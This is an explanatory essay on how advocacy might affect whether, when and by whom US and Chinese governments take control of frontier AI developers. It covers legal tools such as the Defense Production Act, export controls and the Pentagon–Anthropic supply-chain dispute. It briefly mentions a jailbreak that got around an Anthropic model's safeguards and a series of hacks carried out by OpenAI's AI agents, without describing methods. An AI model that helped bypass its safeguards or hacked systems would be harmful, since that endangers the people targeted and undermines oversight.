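# How advocacy could affect whether, when and by whom advanced AI development is brought under state control

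## What state control of AI development means

State control of AI development is a government's power to decide how companies train, secure, release or use the most advanced artificial intelligence, whoever owns those companies. People in the field call the few companies that train the most capable models frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No government owns any of the three. Their products matter to governments in a way that most commercial software does not, because a model that finds security holes for a bank can also find them for an intruder, and because armed forces and intelligence agencies are now among the customers.

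In 2026, how much the state should control AI companies became an ordinary political argument. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) made a conditional case for outright public ownership. Two months earlier, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had argued the opposite. Both are advocacy, which here means any deliberate attempt to change what officials, legislators, companies or the public think or do about state control. Advocates include campaigners, corporate lobbyists and officials who argue within a ministry for a new power.

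### Owning, controlling and merging

State control of AI development is often discussed simply as "nationalisation", which means that a government takes ownership of a company or its key assets. Who owns a developer is a separate question from who makes its decisions, and from how many developers a country allows to exist.

A state can own part of an AI developer without controlling its decisions. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposed a ring-fenced public fund that would hold a small stake, with its voting rights capped or suspended and no special power to direct what a model may say. Citizens would share in the profits, while the company's managers would still choose what to train and when to release it. A state can also gain some control while owning very little. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, discussed non-voting public shares alongside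 proposals for "golden shares". Unlike even a large non-voting stake, a single golden share would let a government veto a company's decision, such as a model release, when public safety is at stake.

A state can control an AI developer without owning any of it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order required the company to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own employees, and that Anthropic responded by disabling customer access to both models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. For more than two weeks, the government had determined whether Anthropic could sell its best models, although it had taken no share in the company and no seat on its board.

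A single project is an arrangement in which a country or alliance allows only one effort to build the most advanced AI. It always involves some state control, because the state needs coercive power over the excluded rivals, but that power need not extend to the project's own decisions. For example, a legislature could license one jointly owned private company to train the largest models and forbid everyone else to try. Private shareholders would own the project, and its directors could still choose its research and release dates. State control also doesn't require a single project, since a government could buy two developers and leave them to compete.

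China shows how much control a state can have over AI companies without buying or merging them. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Beijing steers its AI companies through party channels, model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned enterprises. The companies remain rivals, spread over several cities. According to the article, Beijing avoids an outright takeover because it could drive away engineers and weaken the commercial incentives that made the companies useful to the state, and Beijing has little need to take that risk when it has so many other means of control. The article's account is an interpretation of Chinese policy documents and institutions, and a crisis over Taiwan, for example, might change Beijing's calculation.

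These distinctions matter to advocates because a campaign may win citizens a share of AI profits without changing who makes decisions about training and release. Defeating a nationalisation bill may likewise leave the state's existing powers unchanged.

### Degrees of control

Governments can do more than monitor AI development without taking full ownership of it. Cheng and Katzke (2024) called this range of measures "soft nationalisation" in *Soft Nationalization*, and the term is now used in the AI debate. It means growing state control through contracts, rules, access rights or part-ownership, without a takeover. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to adopt one policy measure after another as their worries about national security grew. They were disputing a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who expected the US government to organise a "Manhattan Project for AI"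 that would consolidate and nationalise frontier research. His scenario combines ownership, control and merger in a single event.

They listed thirteen sets of levers, most of them ranging from light to heavy. For model development, the lightest is a duty to report large training runs, the long computations that produce models. Next comes government approval before any run above a set size, then a renewable licence to do advanced work at all. The heaviest is a ban. For staff, the levers range from security clearances, through limits on foreign travel, to government allocation of researchers, which they acknowledged would amount to conscription. For shares, they range from a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25 per cent to a full buyout.

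Cheng and Katzke gave three reasons why the United States would stop short of a full takeover. American officials believe that private competition produces the country's lead. The parent companies are each worth more than a trillion dollars and have integrated AI research into the rest of their business, which would make a seizure very difficult legally and financially. And a government can get most of what it wants for national security through less drastic measures. The third reason is the strongest, because it would hold even for an official willing to accept the difficulties of a seizure. The other two assume a fairly normal level of alarm. The prospect of lawsuits or a fall in share prices would probably not stop a president who was convinced that one model could decide a war, and Cheng and Katzke still considered total nationalisation possible as a last resort.

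Mild forms of soft nationalisation are hard to distinguish from ordinary contracts and regulation. A contract to supply software to a ministry is not nationalisation of any kind, and inspectors and incident reports are familiar from aviation and nuclear power. Such measures amount to soft nationalisation once they together allow officials to make choices that used to belong to the company. A practical test is whether the company can still refuse what officials ask of it.

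The Cairo Review article, written during the Anthropic dispute, arranges similar measures in escalating stages. The table shows these measures next to comparable levers from Cheng and Katzke's list.

| Stage | What the government gains | Measures in The Cairo Review | Comparable levers in Cheng and Katzke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowledge of what developers are building | Mandatory reporting, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters | Reports on large training runs; permanent government liaisons inside companies |
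| Conditional permission | A say over who may use a model, and when | Gated releases, trusted-user schemes, limits on releasing a model's weights | Prior approval of training runs; lists of permitted customers |
| Operational integration | A working part in development and first call on its results | Classified development, government-directed capacity, secure facilities | Joint management committees; security clearances for researchers |
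| Ownership | Title to the company or its assets | Hard nationalisation, after the other stages fail or after a crisis | Majority stake; full buyout |

The weights in the second row are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

The stages work well as a measure of degree but are less reliable as a timetable. In June 2026 the United States blocked access to a finished model, a step that belongs to the conditional permission stage, before it had any settled system of mandatory reporting. A government could also take a small passive stake in a developer long before it had any part in running it, so the last stage can begin early. Some steps are also reversed. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers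 share safety-test results, but President Trump repealed the order.

In early December 2026, the American frontier developers are still privately owned. They operate under a September accord with Trump that is not legally binding, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The government has still influenced individual releases, enough that the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the result as licensing in all but name. Democrats take over Congress in January, with several bills for binding rules circulating and a president hostile to anything that might slow the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

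### The chain from advocacy to control

An argument for or against state control must go through several steps before it changes who makes decisions about AI development. It must first change someone's beliefs, put a proposal in front of officials, or alter officials' incentives. Usually an event must then make officials willing to act. The legal tool they choose determines what form control takes and who exercises it. How much is left to control depends on when they act.

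Beliefs, proposals and incentives can change independently. An official may come to think that AI is dangerous but have no bill to support, and a well-drafted bill may stall in a committee whose members see no reason to advance it. Incentives can also change while beliefs stay the same. Eastland reported a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI, and connected Trump's new willingness to discuss safety with the coming November elections. That connection is a reporter's interpretation, and OpenAI's AI agents carried out a series of hacks in the same weeks, so the polling can't be assumed to explain all of the change. At every step, it is hard to separate the effects of campaigning from those of events.

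A trigger is an event that makes officials willing to use powers they had left unused or to create new ones. In the Anthropic case, the trigger was a reported "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, which Amazon had found and Anthropic called simple. Export-control law was already available, but earlier controls had applied to chips and other hardware. In June the government became willing to apply the law to a model. The Cairo Review article names four kinds of event that could push the US government further: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

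Once officials are willing to act, they need an instrument, and its seemingly technical details strongly affect who supervises AI companies. Export controls gave the decision to the Commerce Department. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that when the department withdrew the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick recorded in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models as well. A restriction on two products thus led to a continuing relationship with the executive branch. Under the voluntary September accord, by contrast, the companies appoint their own supervisors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by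 31 January 2027.

A mandatory licence is harder to establish. According to Just Security, a president cannot lawfully create one without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, and courts would probably frustrate any attempt. A new act could also name a different holder, meaning the person or body that makes the decisions once control exists. The holder might be a president, a ministry or an independent commission, and a statute could let courts review the holder's actions.

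However, the legal tool does not permanently settle who holds control. The federal centre that assesses new AI models sits in the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million a year. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) cites two former officials who said the White House had become the centre's informal superior, by request and with no change in the law. Outsiders may also be unable to tell who holds control. The administration completed a framework for testing frontier models in August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was still unpublished in mid-October, which left unclear what models it covered.

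A government that acts late may gain full authority over an AI company but little control over the technology, because it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded or that a foreign intelligence service has already copied. The Commerce Department could get Fable 5 withdrawn because customers used the model through services that Anthropic could switch off.

### Whether, when and who

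Compared with what would have happened anyway, advocacy might therefore change whether a government gains a given power, when it does so, and who holds the power afterwards. If Cheng and Katzke are right that control tends to grow along with security concerns, campaigners have limited influence over whether it comes and more over when it comes and who holds it. If control depends on rare political openings, a campaign with a proposal ready when one occurs could decide whether control comes at all.

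Advocates will find it hard to change whether, when or by whom AI development is brought under state control without affecting the others. A group that pushes for binding rules as soon as possible, for example, is in practice also pushing for a larger presidential role, whether or not it wants one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counted 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the incoming Congress, while overriding a presidential veto takes 67 and 290. For anything Trump opposes, the faster routes are therefore measures that he can take himself or that Congress can attach to bills he needs to sign.

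A group that cares most about who holds the power faces the opposite tradeoff. An independent commission with judicial review requires legislation, which takes time, and meanwhile the executive keeps improvising. Demanding a commission could also make state control more likely, since some legislators who would never give such a power to a president might give it to a commission. Which effect is larger depends on how many such legislators there are.

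Opponents of state control can also get the wording they want without preventing control. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expressly declined to authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which gave a cabinet secretary the power to hold back a model under a law that Congress had not written with AI models in mind.

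## The legal and financial tools a government could use

No federal statute gives an American official general authority over the training of advanced AI. A president who wants control must use older laws or persuade Congress to pass a new one. Congress wrote the older laws for steel, uranium, foreign assets and compromised computer parts. Each covers only part of what control would require, and a company can challenge each on different grounds.

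### What a president can seize without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that the armed forces would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and operate most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and in under eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Its decision, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, held that such an order must rest on an act of Congress or the Constitution.

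Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act conflicts with Congress's wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

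The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers conceded that he had not met its conditions and called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. One narrow seizure power survives in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. That wording fits a general-purpose model badly, because banks and students use it too, so a president who seized a frontier developer today would probably lose in court, as Truman did.

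### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act no longer gives the president a general power of seizure, but it still lets him give companies orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts that remain. Title I lets the president require a business to accept a government contract and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Title III lets him offer loans, subsidies and guaranteed purchases to expand production. Title VII includes a power to arrange voluntary agreements among companies. Participants gain a defence against antitrust claims, so rival developers could use such an agreement to pool safety research or even computing power.

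Presidents have delegated most of these powers to cabinet departments, which can act quickly. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier normally has ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject a priority-rated order. Wilful refusal is a crime, although the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Officials can more easily use a rated order to have their order filled first than to change the product. The same rules let a supplier decline an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that a model retrained without its safeguards is a new product, and that its usage policy is one of its terms. The government could reply that the Act would be worthless if suppliers could write their own exemptions. No court has settled the point. Judges might also apply the "major questions" doctrine,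 under which the Supreme Court looks for clear wording from Congress before reading an old statute to grant power over a matter of great economic and political importance.

The Act also lets agencies compel companies to answer questions and produce records. Biden's 2023 order on safety-test results relied on this power. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing. Newsroom America lists the survey among its items on the Act. Officials could use a similar survey to learn what each frontier developer is training, but it would give them no right to stop a training run.

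Congress renews the Act for limited periods, and sometimes late. It lapsed in October and November 2025. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably still place rated orders under existing contracts. The Act was next due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but a stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. By October the administration was using the Act again to fund fuel production, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Unless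 Congress extends it again, most of the Act will expire on the December date. A few provisions are permanent, including one that shields a company from damages when it breaks a private contract to obey the Act.

A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41–0 in April. The restriction would be weaker than it appears, because the president can declare a national emergency himself. Some of the criticism of the Act's growth comes from the libertarian right. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" to subsidise favoured industries.

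### Directing chips to one project

Title I also includes a power of allocation, which lets the president decide who may have a scarce material, service or facility. In theory, a president could use this power to create a single project without buying or seizing any developer.

The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips working together, and few companies can supply them. The president would first have to find that the chips are scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market. Officials would then order chip sellers and data-centre operators to serve the chosen project first. Rival developers would keep their staff, shares and existing models, but would lose the means to train the next model at a competitive scale. The permanent liability shield would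 also prevent them from recovering damages from their suppliers.

There is a precedent for redirecting chips under the Defense Production Act, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act's allocation power in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. A president would find it easiest to redirect chips that suppliers have not yet delivered. Rivals already run large clusters, and officials would have to reassign working data centres to stop them. The Act covers facilities and services as well as materials, but a company that lost a cluster it had paid for could demand compensation. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and an American order does not bind foreign buyers there.

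A harder problem is that the required findings concern scarcity. A president could plausibly find that a defence project needs more chips than it can buy on the open market. It would be much harder to show that the project needs so many that too few would be left for anyone else to train a large model. If the evident purpose were to halt competitors, a judge might treat the findings as a pretext.

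### Emergency powers and export controls

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 works faster than the Defense Production Act. Once a president has declared an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, he can immediately block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could use this power to cut off a developer's foreign investors, customers or data centres, but not to control purely American dealings. Congress also excluded "informational materials" from the law. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exclusion when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok, and a developer could argue that a model's weights or answers deserve the same protection.

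Export controls rest on a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and require no declared emergency. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by sending a letter to a single company. Its rules also apply inside the United States, because they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. The law does not cover an American's use of an American model in the United States. The June 2026 order against Anthropic interrupted domestic use because the company responded by disabling access for all its customers.

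A company has few grounds for challenging an export control in court. Congress exempted these controls from the statute under which courts ordinarily review agency decisions, so the company must usually argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. A First Amendment challenge has some chance of success. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech. But the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. The controls also exclude published software, so the Commerce Department mostly cannot restrict weights that a developer has openly released.

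### Secrecy law

A government might want to stop AI methods from spreading among American companies as well as abroad. Ordinary classification gives it little help. The 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. They can therefore impose secrecy on work that a developer does under government contract, but not on what it discovers independently. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets officials suppress a private inventor's patent application, but a company can avoid this by keeping its method as a trade secret.

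The Atomic Energy Act offers a model for much wider powers. The original 1946 Act gave a civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, a principle lawyers call "born secret". In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence but kept the secrecy rule. An equivalent law for AI could forbid researchers to publish a new training method even if neither they nor their employers had ever worked for the government.

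Only Congress could create such a rule, and courts might then strike it down. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court ever decided whether the born-secret principle is constitutional. The principle would be harder to defend for AI, because the methods that produce a dangerous model also produce the models that schools and hospitals use, and people at rival companies in several countries already know many of those methods.

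### Buying a developer

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, normally the market value. If Congress authorised the purchase and provided the money, officials could buy a frontier developer against its owners' wishes. The owners would have little chance of stopping the purchase in court, but they could litigate over the price for years.

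Buying the companies would be very expensive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, federal judges noted in September 2026 that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts the administration's total defence request for 2027 at about $1.45 trillion. At that valuation, Anthropic alone would cost more than 60 per cent of the request, and its researchers could resign the day after the sale. Schneier and Sanders proposed nationalising the companies if their value collapsed, in which case the purchase would cost far less.

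A government that orders a company to hand over its trade secrets may also have to compensate it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and a developer would certainly argue that its model weights are too. Building government capacity would be cheaper. The 2027 budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which would give officials computing power without a legal fight with any developer. But Congress has to approve the money, and House appropriators have criticised the administration's plan to obtain it outside the regular budget process.

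### Procurement and the Anthropic dispute

A government can also exert control as a customer. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of his department's contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use". The resulting dispute with Anthropic is the best test so far of how much control procurement can provide. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail, based largely on undisputed facts.

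The Pentagon had been using special versions of Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025. The company's usage policy barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic that autumn to drop all its restrictions, the company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon said publicly that it wanted neither use, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported, but it objected to letting a supplier decide.

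On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

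Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. A day later Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. Hegseth never carried out the Defense Production Act threat, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act can force a developer to remove its safeguards.

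He had made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but in April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the appeals judges weighing a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

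In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation challenged there. The statute behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The government had abandoned its claim that the company could alter or switch off Claude during an operation. Lin also ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that they had denied it a hearing beforehand. Nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors' private dealings with the company, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

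Lin did reject Anthropic's argument based on *Youngstown*. She held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked all constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. *Youngstown* thus protects a company better against seizure than against losing the government as a customer.

The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the second designation. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic's practice of training restrictions into Claude met that definition, whatever the company's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's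 "noble intentions". The majority also disagreed with Lin about speech, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", like the words around it, should cover only deliberate subversion or deception.

The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable concern that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product, as Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. But the Pentagon could have addressed that concern by ending the contract, and the majority's reading gives it much broader power. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that officials could now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against any domestic company whose technical restrictions conflict with their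 requirements.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of defence work but not the rest of the government. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) says in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for everyone involved.

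The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop its two limits, and the company became more valuable during the dispute. But Anthropic had told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and a smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might have given in. Other suppliers had already accepted the terms, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that none of them had ever raised the same concerns.

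### Control without seizure in China

Chinese officials have many ways to influence AI companies, and the companies have little chance of resisting them in court. Rules in effect since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion. Officials can delay a release by leaving the registration incomplete. They can also give instructions through party committees inside companies, without publishing an order. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

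The Chinese state is an important customer, and state-owned telecoms groups run many of the country's data centres. Officials can therefore reward a cooperative developer with contracts and cheap computing power. They can also influence which chips companies buy. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. By contrast, an American president who wanted to redirect chips under the Defense Production Act would have to make formal findings and defend them in court.

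Officials can act quickly against a company. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the record share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin and less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. No court intervened, and Ant reorganised its business under the regulators' supervision. In the United States, by contrast, a judge cited Anthropic's public criticism of the government as one of the grounds for ruling in the company's favour.

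With these tools, Beijing has little need to seize a developer. Its control is still limited, because several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights and Beijing, like Washington, cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

### Existing powers and new laws

Advocates who want the government to use an existing power need to persuade only the people who hold it. Hegseth and Trump went from an ultimatum to a government-wide ban in three days. Opponents of such a decision must find a company able and willing to sue. Anthropic waited four weeks for its first favourable ruling and six months for a final judgment in California, and the designation in Washington stayed in force throughout. Acting quickly is also risky for those who want control, because a judge may take the power away from officials who stretch an old law.

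A new statute could provide clearer and more durable authority, but it needs a coalition in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The incoming Democratic majorities don't have enough votes for an override. Even legislation with broad support can move slowly. Four months after the House committee's unanimous vote on the Defense Production Act, no senator had introduced a matching bill.

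Renewing an existing law is often easier than passing a new one, because legislators who do nothing will lose powers that most of them want to keep. Advocates therefore have an opportunity to seek amendments each time the Defense Production Act is due to expire. Supporters of state control could propose an explicit power to allocate computing capacity for AI, and opponents could propose a ban on rated orders that require a developer to remove a safeguard.

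The two Anthropic rulings on supply-chain risk differed largely because the 2010 statute refers to an "adversary" and the 2018 statute refers to "any person." Congress chose both wordings before any company sold a model like Claude. A group that wants to prevent another supply-chain risk designation could ask Congress to add "adversary" to the 2018 law, a much smaller request than a new system of AI regulation.

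## How advocates persuade officials to take control

The most direct way to bring AI development under state control is to persuade the officials who would order it. An advocate must first reach an official who can act, or someone that official trusts. The advocate must then change what the official believes AI will be able to do, and how soon. Finally, the official must want the state to act differently because of this new belief, which may not happen. An official who comes to expect human-level AI within five years might ask for a research budget, a licensing law or nothing.

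Some people think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, is close and that governments have not noticed. Telling officials is one of the few options these people have, and it costs far less than an election campaign. But Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, points out that this approach assumes officials would care more if they had better information, which is not always true. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in early 2025 that he was not there to talk about AI safety, though he had presumably heard the arguments. Whittlestone suggests that advocates also design proposals that serve goals officials already have, such as defending infrastructure against hackers, and draft regulations now to use when interest returns.

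### Powerful or dangerous

Advocates can tell officials that AGI will be powerful or that it will be dangerous, and the choice affects what officials are likely to do.

An official who believes that AGI will decide wars and multiply economic growth will want their own country to have it first. They may therefore support public funding, priority access to chips, and secrecy. Rival governments then have a reason to do the same, because they can't know how the leader would use its advantage, and a race may follow. The official may also want to keep AGI from others, including domestic companies. Some people who worry about AI safety favour government control for the same reason.

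An official who believes developers could lose control of AGI has less reason to hurry. A country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control, and it could also suffer from a rival's mistake. This official is more likely to favour testing, licences, pauses and agreements with other governments.

It is hard to warn officials that AI is dangerous without also suggesting that it is useful. If an AI model breaks into a bank's network in a test, a regulator may want to restrict it, while a general may want it for military use. Officials who are convinced that China will build AGI whatever the United States does may conclude that a fast American project is the least bad option, however dangerous they think the technology is. Advocates of restraint therefore have to persuade officials both that AGI is dangerous and that rivals might hold back as well.

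September 2026 provided a rough test of whether warnings of danger persuade officials. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning about existential risk that went viral. Amodei then called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" early in the month but signed the accord with AI executives on 29 September. Meanwhile, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Officials and companies did move towards restraint, but only voluntarily, and that month's hacks by AI agents may have influenced them as much as the warnings did.

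### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

The best-known attempt to persuade officials that AGI will be powerful is *Situational Awareness*, an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. In its chapter on state control, *IV. The Project*, he forecast that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies might remain private and compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

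Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction, but he also argued that a government project was the only sane option. His first reason was security. He thought AI systems much smarter than people would be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than almost anything else it could steal, and that anyone who copied their weights would gain the whole American lead at once. He doubted that any private company could withstand a determined Chinese attempt to steal them. In his view, only a state could fully provide the vetting, constant monitoring and physically defended data centres needed to protect them.

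He also argued that what might become the world's most powerful weapon should be under a legitimate chain of command. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for generations. He wrote that AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them, apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

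He argues that competition could keep companies from slowing down for safety. Suppose that tests of a new model give ambiguous warnings and its developer wants to delay the next training run by three months. A company with close rivals may be unable to wait that long without falling behind, whereas a national project with a clear lead could use part of that lead to work on safety. He also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow, because the decisive period might last only about a year.

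The security argument is the hardest to answer, because theft would undermine a company's safety precautions as well as its business. But it mainly supports having the state protect data centres and staff, which a government could do for several competing developers. The case for merging those developers depends more on the safety argument. Aschenbrenner's message works against his aim here, because officials who fund a project for fear of losing to China will be reluctant to stop it for three months over an ambiguous test. He admitted that he was not confident a government project would handle such decisions competently.

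The comparison with the atomic bomb is also disputed. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, has questioned whether an effort to make a handful of bombs is a good template for an organisation that builds AGI. Unlike a bomb, which has one use, a general-purpose AI model has customers across many industries before it is finished.

### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which the commission's 12 members approved unanimously. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. It can advise but cannot spend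 money or give orders.

The commissioners proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the defense secretary give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority levels for government orders under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others.

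The programme was much more limited than the project Aschenbrenner had in mind. Neither measure would merge the developers, move researchers to a secure site or let officials decide when to train or release a model. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, just as the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had relied on contracts with industry. He said the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Becoming the developers' largest customer would give the government influence over them, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic later showed, but the companies would remain separate and private.

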